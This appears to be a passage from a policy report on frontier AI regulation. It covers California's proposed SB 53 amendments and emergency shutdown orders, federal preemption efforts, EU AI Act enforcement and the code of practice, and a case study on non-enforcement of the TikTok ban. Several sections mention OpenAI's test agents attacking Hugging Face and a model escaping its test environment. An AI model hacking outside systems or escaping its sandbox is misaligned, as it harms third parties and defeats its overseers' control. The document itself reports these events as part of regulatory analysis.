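The recommendations, released in November, call for the state to set mandatory baseline standards for every large developer and for independent organisations to test models throughout training and release (Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026)). The state could also cap the use of AI to develop more capable AI.

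CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists several changes that would fix weaknesses in SB 53. Companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. The state would license auditors and might assign them to companies. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs that choose them.

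The most powerful proposal would let state officials order a company to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that the order would take effect at once, and the company could then ask a court to suspend it. Usually, a state must persuade a judge before it can make a company stop. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed.

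None of this was law at the start of December. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, legislators return on 7 December, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through.

### The campaign in Washington

In 2025 a budget bill in Congress contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. President Trump then tried to restrain the states without new legislation.

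On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes its two main tools. The order required the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws. States with "onerous" AI laws would also lose access to federal broadband programme funds meant for purposes other than building networks.

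In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework in which it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework changed no state law. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement arguing that federal law implicitly displaces a state law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict.

Colorado's 2024 act addressed discrimination, not catastrophic risk. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent unfair treatment by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version lost "many important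 safety and testing requirements".

It is hard to say how much the lawsuits contributed to Colorado's rewrite. Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it, and legislators had already delayed it in 2025. But the federal government got a weaker state law without winning in court, and other states can see that. The rewrite also left the government's legal theory untested. When the FTC proposed its statement seven weeks later, the law it used as its example was already being replaced.

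### Why an executive order cannot displace a state law

The US Constitution makes itself, acts of Congress and treaties "supreme" over state law. A president's instruction to federal agencies is none of these. Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, usually comes from a statute. The statute may say that it overrides state law, regulate a field so thoroughly that it leaves no room for the states, or conflict with what a state requires. An agency regulation can also preempt state law, but only if Congress gave the agency power to issue that regulation.

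The Supreme Court applied this principle in 2008, after President George W. Bush told state courts to follow an international court's ruling on Mexican prisoners. Texas refused, and the Court held that the president could not turn the ruling into binding domestic law on his own. Trump's order goes less far, since it mostly tells federal lawyers to sue. Those lawyers still need a judge to find that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law, and no federal statute yet regulates frontier safety as SB 53 does.

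EPIC makes the same objection to the FTC's proposal, arguing that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement explains how an agency reads the law, so a company's lawyers could cite it, but it would not bind a state.

The task force could also argue that a state law burdens trade between states too heavily, though in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge of that kind to California's rules on how out-of-state farmers house pigs whose meat is sold in California. The First Amendment may be a greater threat to state laws. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderate controversial content. A company could claim that SB 53 similarly compels it to speak. The state would answer that SB 53 requires facts about the company's own safety practices, which are less contentious than its views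 on hate speech. Wiblin considers a court challenge a bigger risk to California's plans than Congress, which he expects to be reluctant to override them.

Withholding federal money can work even when a legal argument against a state law fails, because the state may change its law rather than lose the funds. Congress can attach clear conditions to federal grants. A president who adds a condition that Congress did not authorise risks a lawsuit, but the state may go without the money while it waits for a ruling.

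The federal government could also limit SB 53 without any new statute, because the act does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If the Pentagon bought a model for classified work and the contract forbade the developer to publish anything about it, the developer would not have to publish a transparency report that broke the contract. This makes sense for military secrets, but it also lets two parties to a contract set aside part of a public law, and outsiders may not be able to read the contract. A judge would have to decide whether the contract and the act really conflicted.

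### One national rule or several enforcers

Technology companies argue that dozens of different state laws would slow the adoption of AI and burden small firms most. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035. Of this, $561 billion is extra tax revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The association assumes that businesses would adopt AI faster under one set of rules, become more productive and therefore pay more tax, and it uses its own figures for adoption and productivity.

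Even if those figures were right, they would have little bearing on frontier safety laws, because the 131 new laws cover all kinds of AI. A shop that uses a chatbot has no duties under SB 53. The few companies that do can write one framework for California and New York, and can meet both states' usual incident deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. Anthropic, one of these companies, said it would prefer a federal rule but supported SB 53 because AI development would continue before Washington reached agreement, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

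The case for a national rule is stronger for a power to shut down models than for publication duties. If California halted a model, the shutdown could disrupt hospitals or banks in states whose voters had no say in the decision. Federal officials may also know about threats that they cannot share with a governor's office. And two states could give a company conflicting orders, which is less of a problem with publication duties.

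The main reason to keep several enforcers is that one may decline to act. If three attorneys general each have a 50 percent chance of pursuing a breach and decide independently, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent. The real gain is smaller because officials watch the same news and share political allies, but the company can no longer escape by winning over one office. Bonta said, "The more watchdogs, the better" (TheWrap's *Rob Bonta*). He has also warned against giving Congress sole authority when it has failed for years to pass rules on data protection and AI (The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*).

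The response to the Hugging Face attack supports him. The federal government did not require incident reporting afterwards, but California investigated and sued. The Iowa Attorney General's Office, under the Republican Brenna Bird, led a separate coalition of states that pressed OpenAI for answers, so interest in the case was bipartisan.

States also lack some of the federal government's conflicts of interest. The federal government buys these models for its military and has discussed owning shares in the companies that make them. California has its own conflict, though, because it collects a great deal of income tax from people who became rich through the technology industry.

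Congress could set a national minimum without removing states as enforcers. Representative Lori Trahan now wants her FRONTIER Act to use floor preemption, which would displace weaker state laws and leave stricter ones in force. This would protect people in states that have passed no AI safety laws, but it would not give the industry a single rule, because California could still go further.

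## The European Union's AI Act and its negotiated code of practice

The European Union has a single set of safety rules for frontier models in the AI Act, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments passed in 2024. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, is the main enforcer and acts mostly through its AI Office. The Act sets out the extra duties for the most powerful models in four short clauses. A separate code of practice, which outside experts wrote after consulting the companies, has about 20 pages on how to meet them.

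The code, like the voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024, does not bind companies that decline to sign it. But those companies must still meet the Act's obligations, and the Commission can fine them if they do not.

### Which models, and what their developers owe

The duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models that match the most advanced ones and could cause large-scale harm. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission can add a model below the threshold because of factors such as its number of users or access to tools. It can also adjust the threshold without a new law.

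A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for these models, the developer can argue that its model is less capable than the computing power suggests. If the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. Publishing the model's weights does not exempt the developer from these duties.

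The four clauses, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces, require a developer to:

- test the model with up-to-date methods, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing, releasing or using it
- report serious incidents "without undue delay"
- protect the model and the computers it runs on.

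These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to make older ones comply, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act*. The clauses don't specify how much risk is too much, and "undue delay" could mean two days or two months.

### How the experts wrote the code

Thirteen independent experts drew up the code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the groups responsible for the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

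The companies had a reason to negotiate because they could influence the code's text but could not avoid rules by refusing to agree on it. According to *Article 56 codes of practice*, the Act allowed the Commission to impose common rules of its own if the experts did not finish the code by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office found it inadequate.

Industry submissions complained that the early drafts were too prescriptive and would freeze safety methods that were still changing quickly. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) contained 16 commitments on systemic risk, with tighter reporting duties instead of numerical performance indicators. The final version, published on 10 July, has ten commitments. Drafters can merge commitments without dropping any, so the shorter list doesn't prove that the companies won. The final text is weak on whistleblower protection, though.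 It mentions a policy against retaliation only as one example of a "healthy risk culture" and otherwise leaves protection to a separate EU directive.

### What a signatory promises

Each signatory writes a safety framework, as under California's law. For each main risk, the signatory must define measurable levels of capability, describe the safeguards each level would need and justify how much risk it will accept. It must also add a safety margin, because tests can miss some of what a model can do.

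Under the code's strongest rule, a company may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it must first fix the problem, and must withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary. Unlike OpenAI's and Anthropic's own frameworks, the rule has no exception for a developer whose rivals are moving faster. A company could try to write that exception into its definition of acceptable risk, but it would have to defend the definition to the AI Office.

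By the time it releases a model, the company must give the Office a report with its reasons for proceeding and the results of its tests. The report has to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can judge the results for themselves. The company can leave out only what national security law requires it to leave out. It does not need the Office's approval, however, and can release the model as soon as it has handed over the report. (The Office can even allow a company acting in good faith to send a short version first and the full report up to 15 business days later.)

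After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent testers free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. A signatory normally can't delay a tester's findings by more than 30 business days.

The code also replaces "undue delay" with deadlines, which start when the company learns that its model was involved. The company has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would fall under the five-day rule if the Act covered the model. California's law did not require OpenAI to report that attack.

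### Signing, refusing and signing in part

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. According to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, Meta refused to sign because it thought the code would hold back innovation, and said Europe was on "the wrong path".

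xAI signed only the code's safety chapter because it considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful, Outlook Business reported. It therefore has to find another way to show that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements.

A company that signs the code mainly gets an easier relationship with its regulator. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing says that the Commission will focus on whether signatories keep to the code. The Commission also promised not to treat signatories as having broken their commitments if they needed time to carry them out in the first year. It must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. But under the code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

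A company that doesn't sign the code must report what it does instead and explain why that is enough, for instance by comparing its measures with the code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. Meta can therefore reject the code but may still have to account for each difference from it, which makes the code less voluntary than its name suggests and gives Meta some reason to complain.

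A signatory can withdraw at any time. If Google withdrew the day before a release, it would lose the friendlier treatment signatories get but still have to meet all four duties in Article 55. If it remained a signatory but deleted an inconvenient rule from its framework, as SB 53 allows in California, the Commission could object that the new framework no longer meets the Act's standard.

### The AI Office's powers, step by step

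| Step | What the Commission or its AI Office can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Article 91) | Request documents and other information from the developer | It must give the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model, or appoint outside experts to do so, with access that can include source code | The information was insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate |
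| Mitigation (Article 93) | Request measures to reduce a risk | An evaluation raised "serious and substantiated concern" |
| Restriction (Article 93) | Request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The request is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Fine (Article 101) | Up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer acted intentionally or negligently and has had a chance to respond |

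The Commission can fine a company that refuses a request to provide documents under Article 91, give access to its model under Article 92 or withdraw the model under Article 93. It doesn't need a judge's approval first, whereas an American attorney general usually has to persuade a court to issue an injunction. But the Commission can't itself switch off a model, so a rich company could accept the fine rather than withdraw its model.

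Before making a request, the Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. Unlike the FTC in the Facebook case, the Commission doesn't first have to accuse the company of deception.

Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and a representative in Europe. It doesn't mention the safety duties in Article 55, a gap that a company's lawyers would probably notice. To get a safety problem fixed, the Commission would have to evaluate the model first, justify restricting it, or impose a fine for the breach.

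The Commission could fine Google up to about $12.1 billion in 2026 if it counted the turnover of the whole group under Google's parent company, Alphabet. That is 3 percent of the roughly $403 billion in revenue Alphabet reported for 2025. SB 53, by contrast, allows at most $1 million per violation. For a company with less than €500 million in turnover, the maximum under the AI Act is €15 million, so a start-up with €100 million in annual revenue could be fined 15 percent of it.

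Article 101 also requires fines to be proportionate, so the maximum is a poor guide to what a company will be fined. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission announced it would fine Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large online platforms. The fine was roughly 0.25 percent of Alphabet's revenue, while the law allows up to 10 percent. In *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (Help Net Security, 2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam says he expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, and that having to stop using a system could do more damage than a one-time penalty.

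A company can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union. The court has "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them, and a company that appeals risks a larger fine. An appeal doesn't automatically suspend a Commission decision, so the company must comply during the case unless the court grants its request for a suspension. The court also makes the final ruling on what the Act means, and the Commission's guidelines don't bind it.

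### The first enforcement cases

The Commission gained its powers to investigate and fine on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their hacking incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI attack from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The two accounts conflict, unless Benifei meant that Parliament and the public had learned of it from the post.

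The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set went to unnamed developers of advanced models and covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office.

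Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed at a Dublin conference in October that the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The questions to the two companies covered much the same subjects as the August requests to unnamed developers, so these may be the same requests. The Commission had found the companies' voluntary answers insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. By mid-October the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty.

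The investigation may fail because the Act might not apply. The Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI was still testing the models that attacked Hugging Face. Some legal experts therefore think the Act doesn't cover the case. A Commission official agreed that the rules don't cover testing, but argued that they apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market.

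The official's reading has some support in the text. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that has escaped onto the internet is acting in those conditions, even though nobody planned the test that way. Article 55 also covers risks that stem from a model's "development". But the duties apply to companies that place a model on the market, and an escape probably doesn't count as doing that. OpenAI could also point out that the attack came before the Commission had the power to fine the company.

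By signing the code, OpenAI promised to track and report incidents over a model's whole life, including before release. But the code is a way for companies to show that they comply with the Act, so if the Act doesn't cover a model, the Commission probably can't fine a company for breaking the code's rules about it.

### Changed deadlines and pressure from Washington

The EU has already loosened parts of the Act. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws, explaining that technical standards and other support for companies were running late. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates.

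| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | No change |
| Ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

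The amendments kept the frontier rules and gave the AI Office more to enforce, including the rules for many AI systems that companies build on their own models. But the EU postponed a major part of the law only days before it was due to apply. Companies that had prepared on time bore costs that slower ones avoided, so some may wait to prepare for the next deadline.

After the fine on Google, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". He has no formal power over the AI Office, but the Commission both chooses which cases to pursue and negotiates trade with the United States for all the member states, so a trade threat puts pressure on the body that chooses the cases. The Office still sent its information requests a few weeks later. Such requests are a small burden on the companies, however, and the Commission would face much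 stronger pressure if it tried to withdraw an American model from the market.

### Too much regulation or too little enforcement

Critics of overregulation object that Europe has written detailed rules for a technology that changes every few months. The code calls for a framework, a long report on each model, regular updates and outside testing, all of which take up the time of people who could be doing safety research. Computing power is also a crude measure of danger. A threshold set in 2024 covers more and more models as training budgets grow, including some well behind the frontier. A developer may decide it is simpler to launch elsewhere first, which would leave European firms with older tools. When it proposed the omnibus, the Commission itself accepted that parts of the Act were hard to carry out.

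Some of these costs can be adjusted. Developers can contest a model's classification, the Commission can raise the threshold, and the AI Office must review the code at least every two years. Small companies may send shorter reports. The heaviest duties also fall on a handful of very large companies, most of which had already promised to test their models and publish frameworks. The complaint is more persuasive for a mid-sized developer whose model crosses the threshold without coming near the frontier, because the developer has to spend money proving that the model isn't dangerous.

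People worried about underenforcement point to how little the Commission has used its powers. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, described Europe's initial response to the Hugging Face attack as "silence". Researchers and civil society groups, including SaferAI, urged the Commission to act "with confidence and resolve". SaferAI's Chloé Touzet said the first three to six months were likely to "set the tone for years".

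Staffing is one reason for doubt. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). They must read the companies' reports, follow up on incidents and test models that change every few months. They have help from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which can alert the Office to a dangerous model, and from a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford (*EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, The Brussels Times).

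Outsiders have few ways to prompt the Office to act. Its public complaints tool doesn't cover the duties on general-purpose models. Companies that build products on a model can file a formal complaint about its developer, and insiders can report problems anonymously through a whistleblower tool. The Office doesn't have to open a case in response to either, and if it declines, no state attorney general can step in the way Bonta did in California.

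For frontier models, the second group of critics has the better case so far. The Act's burdens are real but small relative to these companies' budgets, and by mid-October the companies had paid nothing in penalties under it. Two and a half months is too short to conclude that the Commission won't use its powers, since it has to collect evidence and hear the company before imposing a fine.

### Models kept inside a company or out of Europe

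The Act applies to companies anywhere in the world, but only if they place a model on the EU market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't cover models used only for research or development before release.

The Commission interprets "placing on the market" to include internal use that is essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. The duties would therefore apply to a company that used an unreleased model to screen European job applicants. They probably wouldn't apply if the company used the model only to help design its next one, although the Commission could argue that this work was essential to a later product. Using a model for AI research may be more dangerous than using it for screening, because faster research could produce capabilities that nobody has tested. California's SB 53 is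 stronger on this point, because the risk summaries that large developers send the state cover internal use.

The code gives the AI Office some indirect information about unreleased models. A signatory's report must describe how the company has used the model to develop or test other models, and outline how it plans to improve the model over the next six months. But the report is due only when the company releases a model in Europe. If the company kept its best model in-house for a year before releasing it, the Office might learn of that model's abilities a year late.

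A company can also sell a model in the United States and withhold it from Europe. Giving up such a large market is a real deterrent for a company that needs the revenue. But the Commission could not demand tests or a recall of a withheld model, even if someone in another country used it to attack a European hospital. The official's argument about escaped models might let the Commission treat such an attack as an effect on the EU market, but that would stretch the argument much further than in the Hugging Face case, because the developer would have chosen not to sell the model in Europe.

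## The TikTok law, which the government chose not to enforce

The European Commission's willingness to enforce the AI Act is largely untested. The US government faced such a test in January 2025, when a law against TikTok took effect. Congress had passed the law by large majorities and the Supreme Court had upheld it without dissent, but two presidents in a row declined to enforce it. Officials had earlier pursued the same aim through a contract.

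TikTok had about 170 million users in the United States. Its owner, ByteDance, has large operations in China, where the law can require it to give data to the government. American officials feared that China would use the app to gather information about Americans and secretly influence which videos they saw.

### The agreement that officials never signed

In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American operations. ByteDance sued, and in February 2021 a court paused the case so that the company could negotiate with the new Biden administration. The talks were with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agency heads that reviews foreign takeovers. The two sides exchanged about 20 drafts of a national security agreement. The last, dated 23 August 2022, appears in the Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2024). It had four main safeguards,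 according to the D.C. Circuit (2024):

- A new American subsidiary would control access to American users' data, and the government would approve its key managers.
- The subsidiary could share private data, such as passwords and direct messages, with ByteDance only under restricted procedures. It could still send ByteDance public videos and some other data.
- Oracle, an American software company, would store the data and inspect TikTok's source code, including the algorithm that recommends videos.
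- The government could order TikTok to suspend its American service after certain breaches, such as running code that Oracle had not reviewed.

This came close to the outside supervision that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose for AI laboratories. But officials doubted they could tell whether ByteDance was complying. A Justice Department official, David Newman, called a review of every line of code "a monumental undertaking". Even a complete review would not reveal influence that China exerted through the app's commercial features. The government could use the shutdown right only after a listed breach, not on a warning from its intelligence agencies. ByteDance would also keep writing the code, partly in China, and officials did not trust it to act in good faith.

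TikTok's witnesses answered these points in evidence filed with the Supreme Court (2024). Steven Weber argued that no software company could pass a perfect review, that Oracle could focus on changes to the code, and that people appoint outside monitors because they don't trust the other side. William Farrell, the subsidiary's security officer, said officials never raised several of their objections during the talks. TikTok asked for meetings in December 2022 and February 2023 but did not get them.

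Weber is right that a monitor can replace some trust, but only for breaches it can detect. Oracle could probably notice a large transfer of private data from its servers, but it would have much more trouble noticing that the algorithm had begun to slightly favour one kind of political video.

### What Congress wrote instead

President Biden signed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act on 24 April 2024. The House had voted for it by 352 to 65, and the Senate by 79 to 18 as part of a larger spending bill. The Act gave ByteDance 270 days, until 19 January 2025, to sell TikTok. If ByteDance did not sell by then, the Act would bar app stores from distributing or updating TikTok in the United States and internet hosts from supporting it.

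The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days. To do so, he had to certify to Congress that he had identified a path to a sale, that there was evidence of significant progress, and that the binding legal agreements were in place.

Congress avoided much of the verification problem by regulating app stores and hosting companies. Anyone can check whether Apple's store offers TikTok without reading source code. Most of these companies are also American, so US courts can reach them easily.

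An app store or host that broke the law could owe up to $5,000 for each user who accessed, maintained or updated the app as a result, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). For 170 million users, the maximum is $850 billion. A store would owe only for the users it had served, and a judge could set a much lower figure, but even 1 percent of the maximum would be $8.5 billion.

Only the attorney general could sue to collect the Act's penalties. Under the Act's text, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Prohibition on transfer of personally identifiable sensitive data of United States individuals*, the attorney general "shall" investigate possible violations and "shall pursue enforcement" after finding one. The Act has no provision for what happens if the attorney general does neither.

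### Upheld on Friday, set aside on Monday

TikTok and some of its users argued that the law violated their freedom of speech. On 17 January 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). It held that the government had an important interest in preventing China from obtaining the data of 170 million people, and that the law did not restrict much more speech than necessary. Justice Neil Gorsuch noted that officials had spent years exploring alternatives with TikTok. The failed contract helped the government defend the law because it showed that officials had tried something milder first.

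Tech Policy Press (2025) reported that Biden, who had three days left in office, did not intend to enforce the ban. Apple and Google removed TikTok from their stores anyway. On 20 January, his first day back in office, Trump ordered the Justice Department to take no action for 75 days. He did not use the 90-day extension, which required the certification to Congress.

Apple and Google still kept the app out of their stores until 13 February. They restored it after Attorney General Pam Bondi assured them in writing that she would not enforce the ban immediately, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in MuckRock's *Attorney General Letters Implementing Executive Order 14166 Application of PAFACA Act*. The D.C. Circuit had foreseen this, writing that the risk of penalties could make companies drop TikTok even if nobody enforced the law. The government generally has five years to sue for civil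 penalties, so a later attorney general could have sued the stores for what they did under Trump.

Bondi's letters were meant to remove that risk. In April 2025 the Justice Department told Apple that the company had "committed no violation of the Act" and that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims against it. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, lists ten companies that received letters, including Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. No court has decided whether the letters would bind a later attorney general.

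Bondi argued on constitutional grounds that the law had to give way to Trump's "core presidential" powers. She wrote that he had decided a shutdown would interfere with his national security and foreign affairs duties, according to Geek News Central's *Trump Claims Sweeping Power To Nullify Laws, Letters on TikTok Ban* (2025), which summarises a New York Times report. The public learned of this reasoning only in July 2025, through lawsuits over public records.

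### The sale and the algorithm

Trump postponed enforcement four more times in 2025. On 22 January 2026, just over a year after the deadline, a new joint venture took over TikTok's American operations. Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX each own 15 percent, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech executives sue Trump and Bondi over TikTok deal*. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just below the 20 percent at which the law would treat the venture as foreign-controlled.

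The law also requires that a sale rule out any "operational relationship" with ByteDance, including cooperation on running the recommendation algorithm. CBS News' *Tech investors sue Trump administration, accusing it of violating TikTok ban* (2026) reports the critics' main complaint, that ByteDance still owns the algorithm and licenses it to the venture. The venture is supposed to retrain it on American users' data.

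The deal's defenders can argue that licensing software is different from helping to run it, and that Congress left the president to determine whether a sale qualifies. The licensing argument would be good if ByteDance had handed over a single copy of the software and had no further involvement. But critics allege that the two businesses still share software systems and staff, and that ByteDance keeps a board seat and runs the e-commerce and marketing. If they are right, the deal is very hard to reconcile with the law's wording.

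The outcome also looks a lot like the agreement officials rejected in 2022. A separate American company holds the data, Oracle has a central role, and the algorithm comes from ByteDance. But the statute did end ByteDance's majority ownership of the American business, which the draft agreement would not have done.

### Why almost nobody could sue

The companies the law restricted had no reason to object when the government did not enforce it, and most TikTok users wanted to keep the app. Members of Congress generally can't sue just because the executive is not enforcing a law they voted for.

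Anyone else needed standing to sue, and the Supreme Court has long held that private people have no legal interest in whether the government prosecutes someone else. Judges also presume that they cannot review a decision not to enforce a law, although Congress can overcome that presumption with a clear enough command.

Even someone with a real injury can sue only if a law allows it. In August 2025, a D.C. Circuit panel ruled that two nonprofits that had lost foreign aid money "lack a cause of action" against the Trump administration (TRT World, *US appeals court allows Trump to cut billions in foreign aid*). The TikTok law doesn't let private people sue an app store or host that breaks it. It allows challenges to the government's decisions under the law, but only in the D.C. Circuit and within 90 days.

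Two software engineers brought such a challenge on 5 March 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*. Zhaocheng Tan owns shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Garrett Reid owns shares in Meta. They say the deal hurt their investments by helping a competitor. A former ByteDance employee later joined them, alleging that he lost his job and his shares lost value because of the sale. The plaintiffs want the court to declare the extensions and the sale unlawful and to order the attorney general to investigate.

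The government replied that shareholders can't sue over harm to their companies, and that the petitioners were too late. It counts the 90-day limit for a challenge from 25 September 2025, when Trump signed an order approving the plan for the deal. By that count, the deadline was 24 December, four weeks before the sale was complete. The petitioners count from the completion on 22 January, which would put them well within the limit.

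Alphabet and Meta could have claimed a more direct injury than their shareholders could, but neither is a party to the case. Alphabet had a reason to stay out, since Bondi's letters protected Google. In July the D.C. Circuit declined to dismiss the case immediately and left the government's objections to the judges who will hear it in full. The case was still pending in mid-November.

### Discretion or suspension

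Prosecutors can't pursue every violation, and the Constitution makes the president responsible for carrying laws out. Presidents before Trump also delayed enforcement, as when the Obama administration postponed penalties for employers that did not offer health insurance. Immediate enforcement against TikTok would have cut off an app that half the country used, in the middle of difficult negotiations with China. Waiting led to a sale that gave TikTok new majority owners and let its users keep the app.

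The objection is that Congress had already decided how long a president could wait and on what conditions. Trump waited about four times as long as Congress allowed and, according to the petition that Net Influencer describes, never made the required certification. A prosecutor who drops one case leaves the law in place for everyone else, but Bondi told a whole group of companies in advance that they could carry on and that doing so was not a violation.

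This resembles the power to suspend laws that James II claimed in England. Parliament declared that power illegal in the Bill of Rights of 1689, as part of the settlement that North and Weingast credit with making the Crown's promises believable. Bondi's reasoning is also hard to limit to TikTok, because a president could say that many laws interfere with national security.

The objection is the stronger argument, though it is weaker for the first 75 days. Trump took office the day after the deadline and had some reason to want time to find a buyer. A year of delay is much harder to defend, as are letters promising that no later government would collect the fines.

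### What Congress could have written differently

Congress could have let state attorneys general enforce the law too, and at least one of them might have sued Apple or Google in 2025. But that would also have allowed a single state to disrupt the president's negotiations with a foreign government.

Congress could also have let private parties sue the stores and hosts. A rival that loses advertising to TikTok has a concrete injury, so it would probably have standing. Letting private plaintiffs collect the fine of $5,000 per user would be dangerous, since a claim covering just 100,000 users would come to $500 million. Congress could allow them to seek only an injunction and their legal costs. Even then, some companies might use the law to harass competitors, and others that depend on the government's goodwill might not sue at all.

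The ban took effect automatically, but the penalties required a lawsuit. Congress could have attached a consequence that needed no prosecutor, for example by removing some of an app store's legal protections in private lawsuits for as long as it carried TikTok. A president would find that difficult to block, but also difficult to pause for a good reason, such as a sale due to close a week after the deadline.

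A more modest change would have been to bar the attorney general from waiving claims in advance and give the government ten years to sue instead of five. Apple and Google waited for a letter before restoring TikTok, so they might have kept it out of their app stores longer if no letter could protect them. But a company that relied on one president's assurance could then face enormous fines under the next, and the Justice Department would find it harder to settle reasonable cases. A president might also challenge the restriction as unconstitutional.

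Of these options, letting competitors seek injunctions and banning advance waivers would together probably have done the most to get the law enforced without unacceptable drawbacks.

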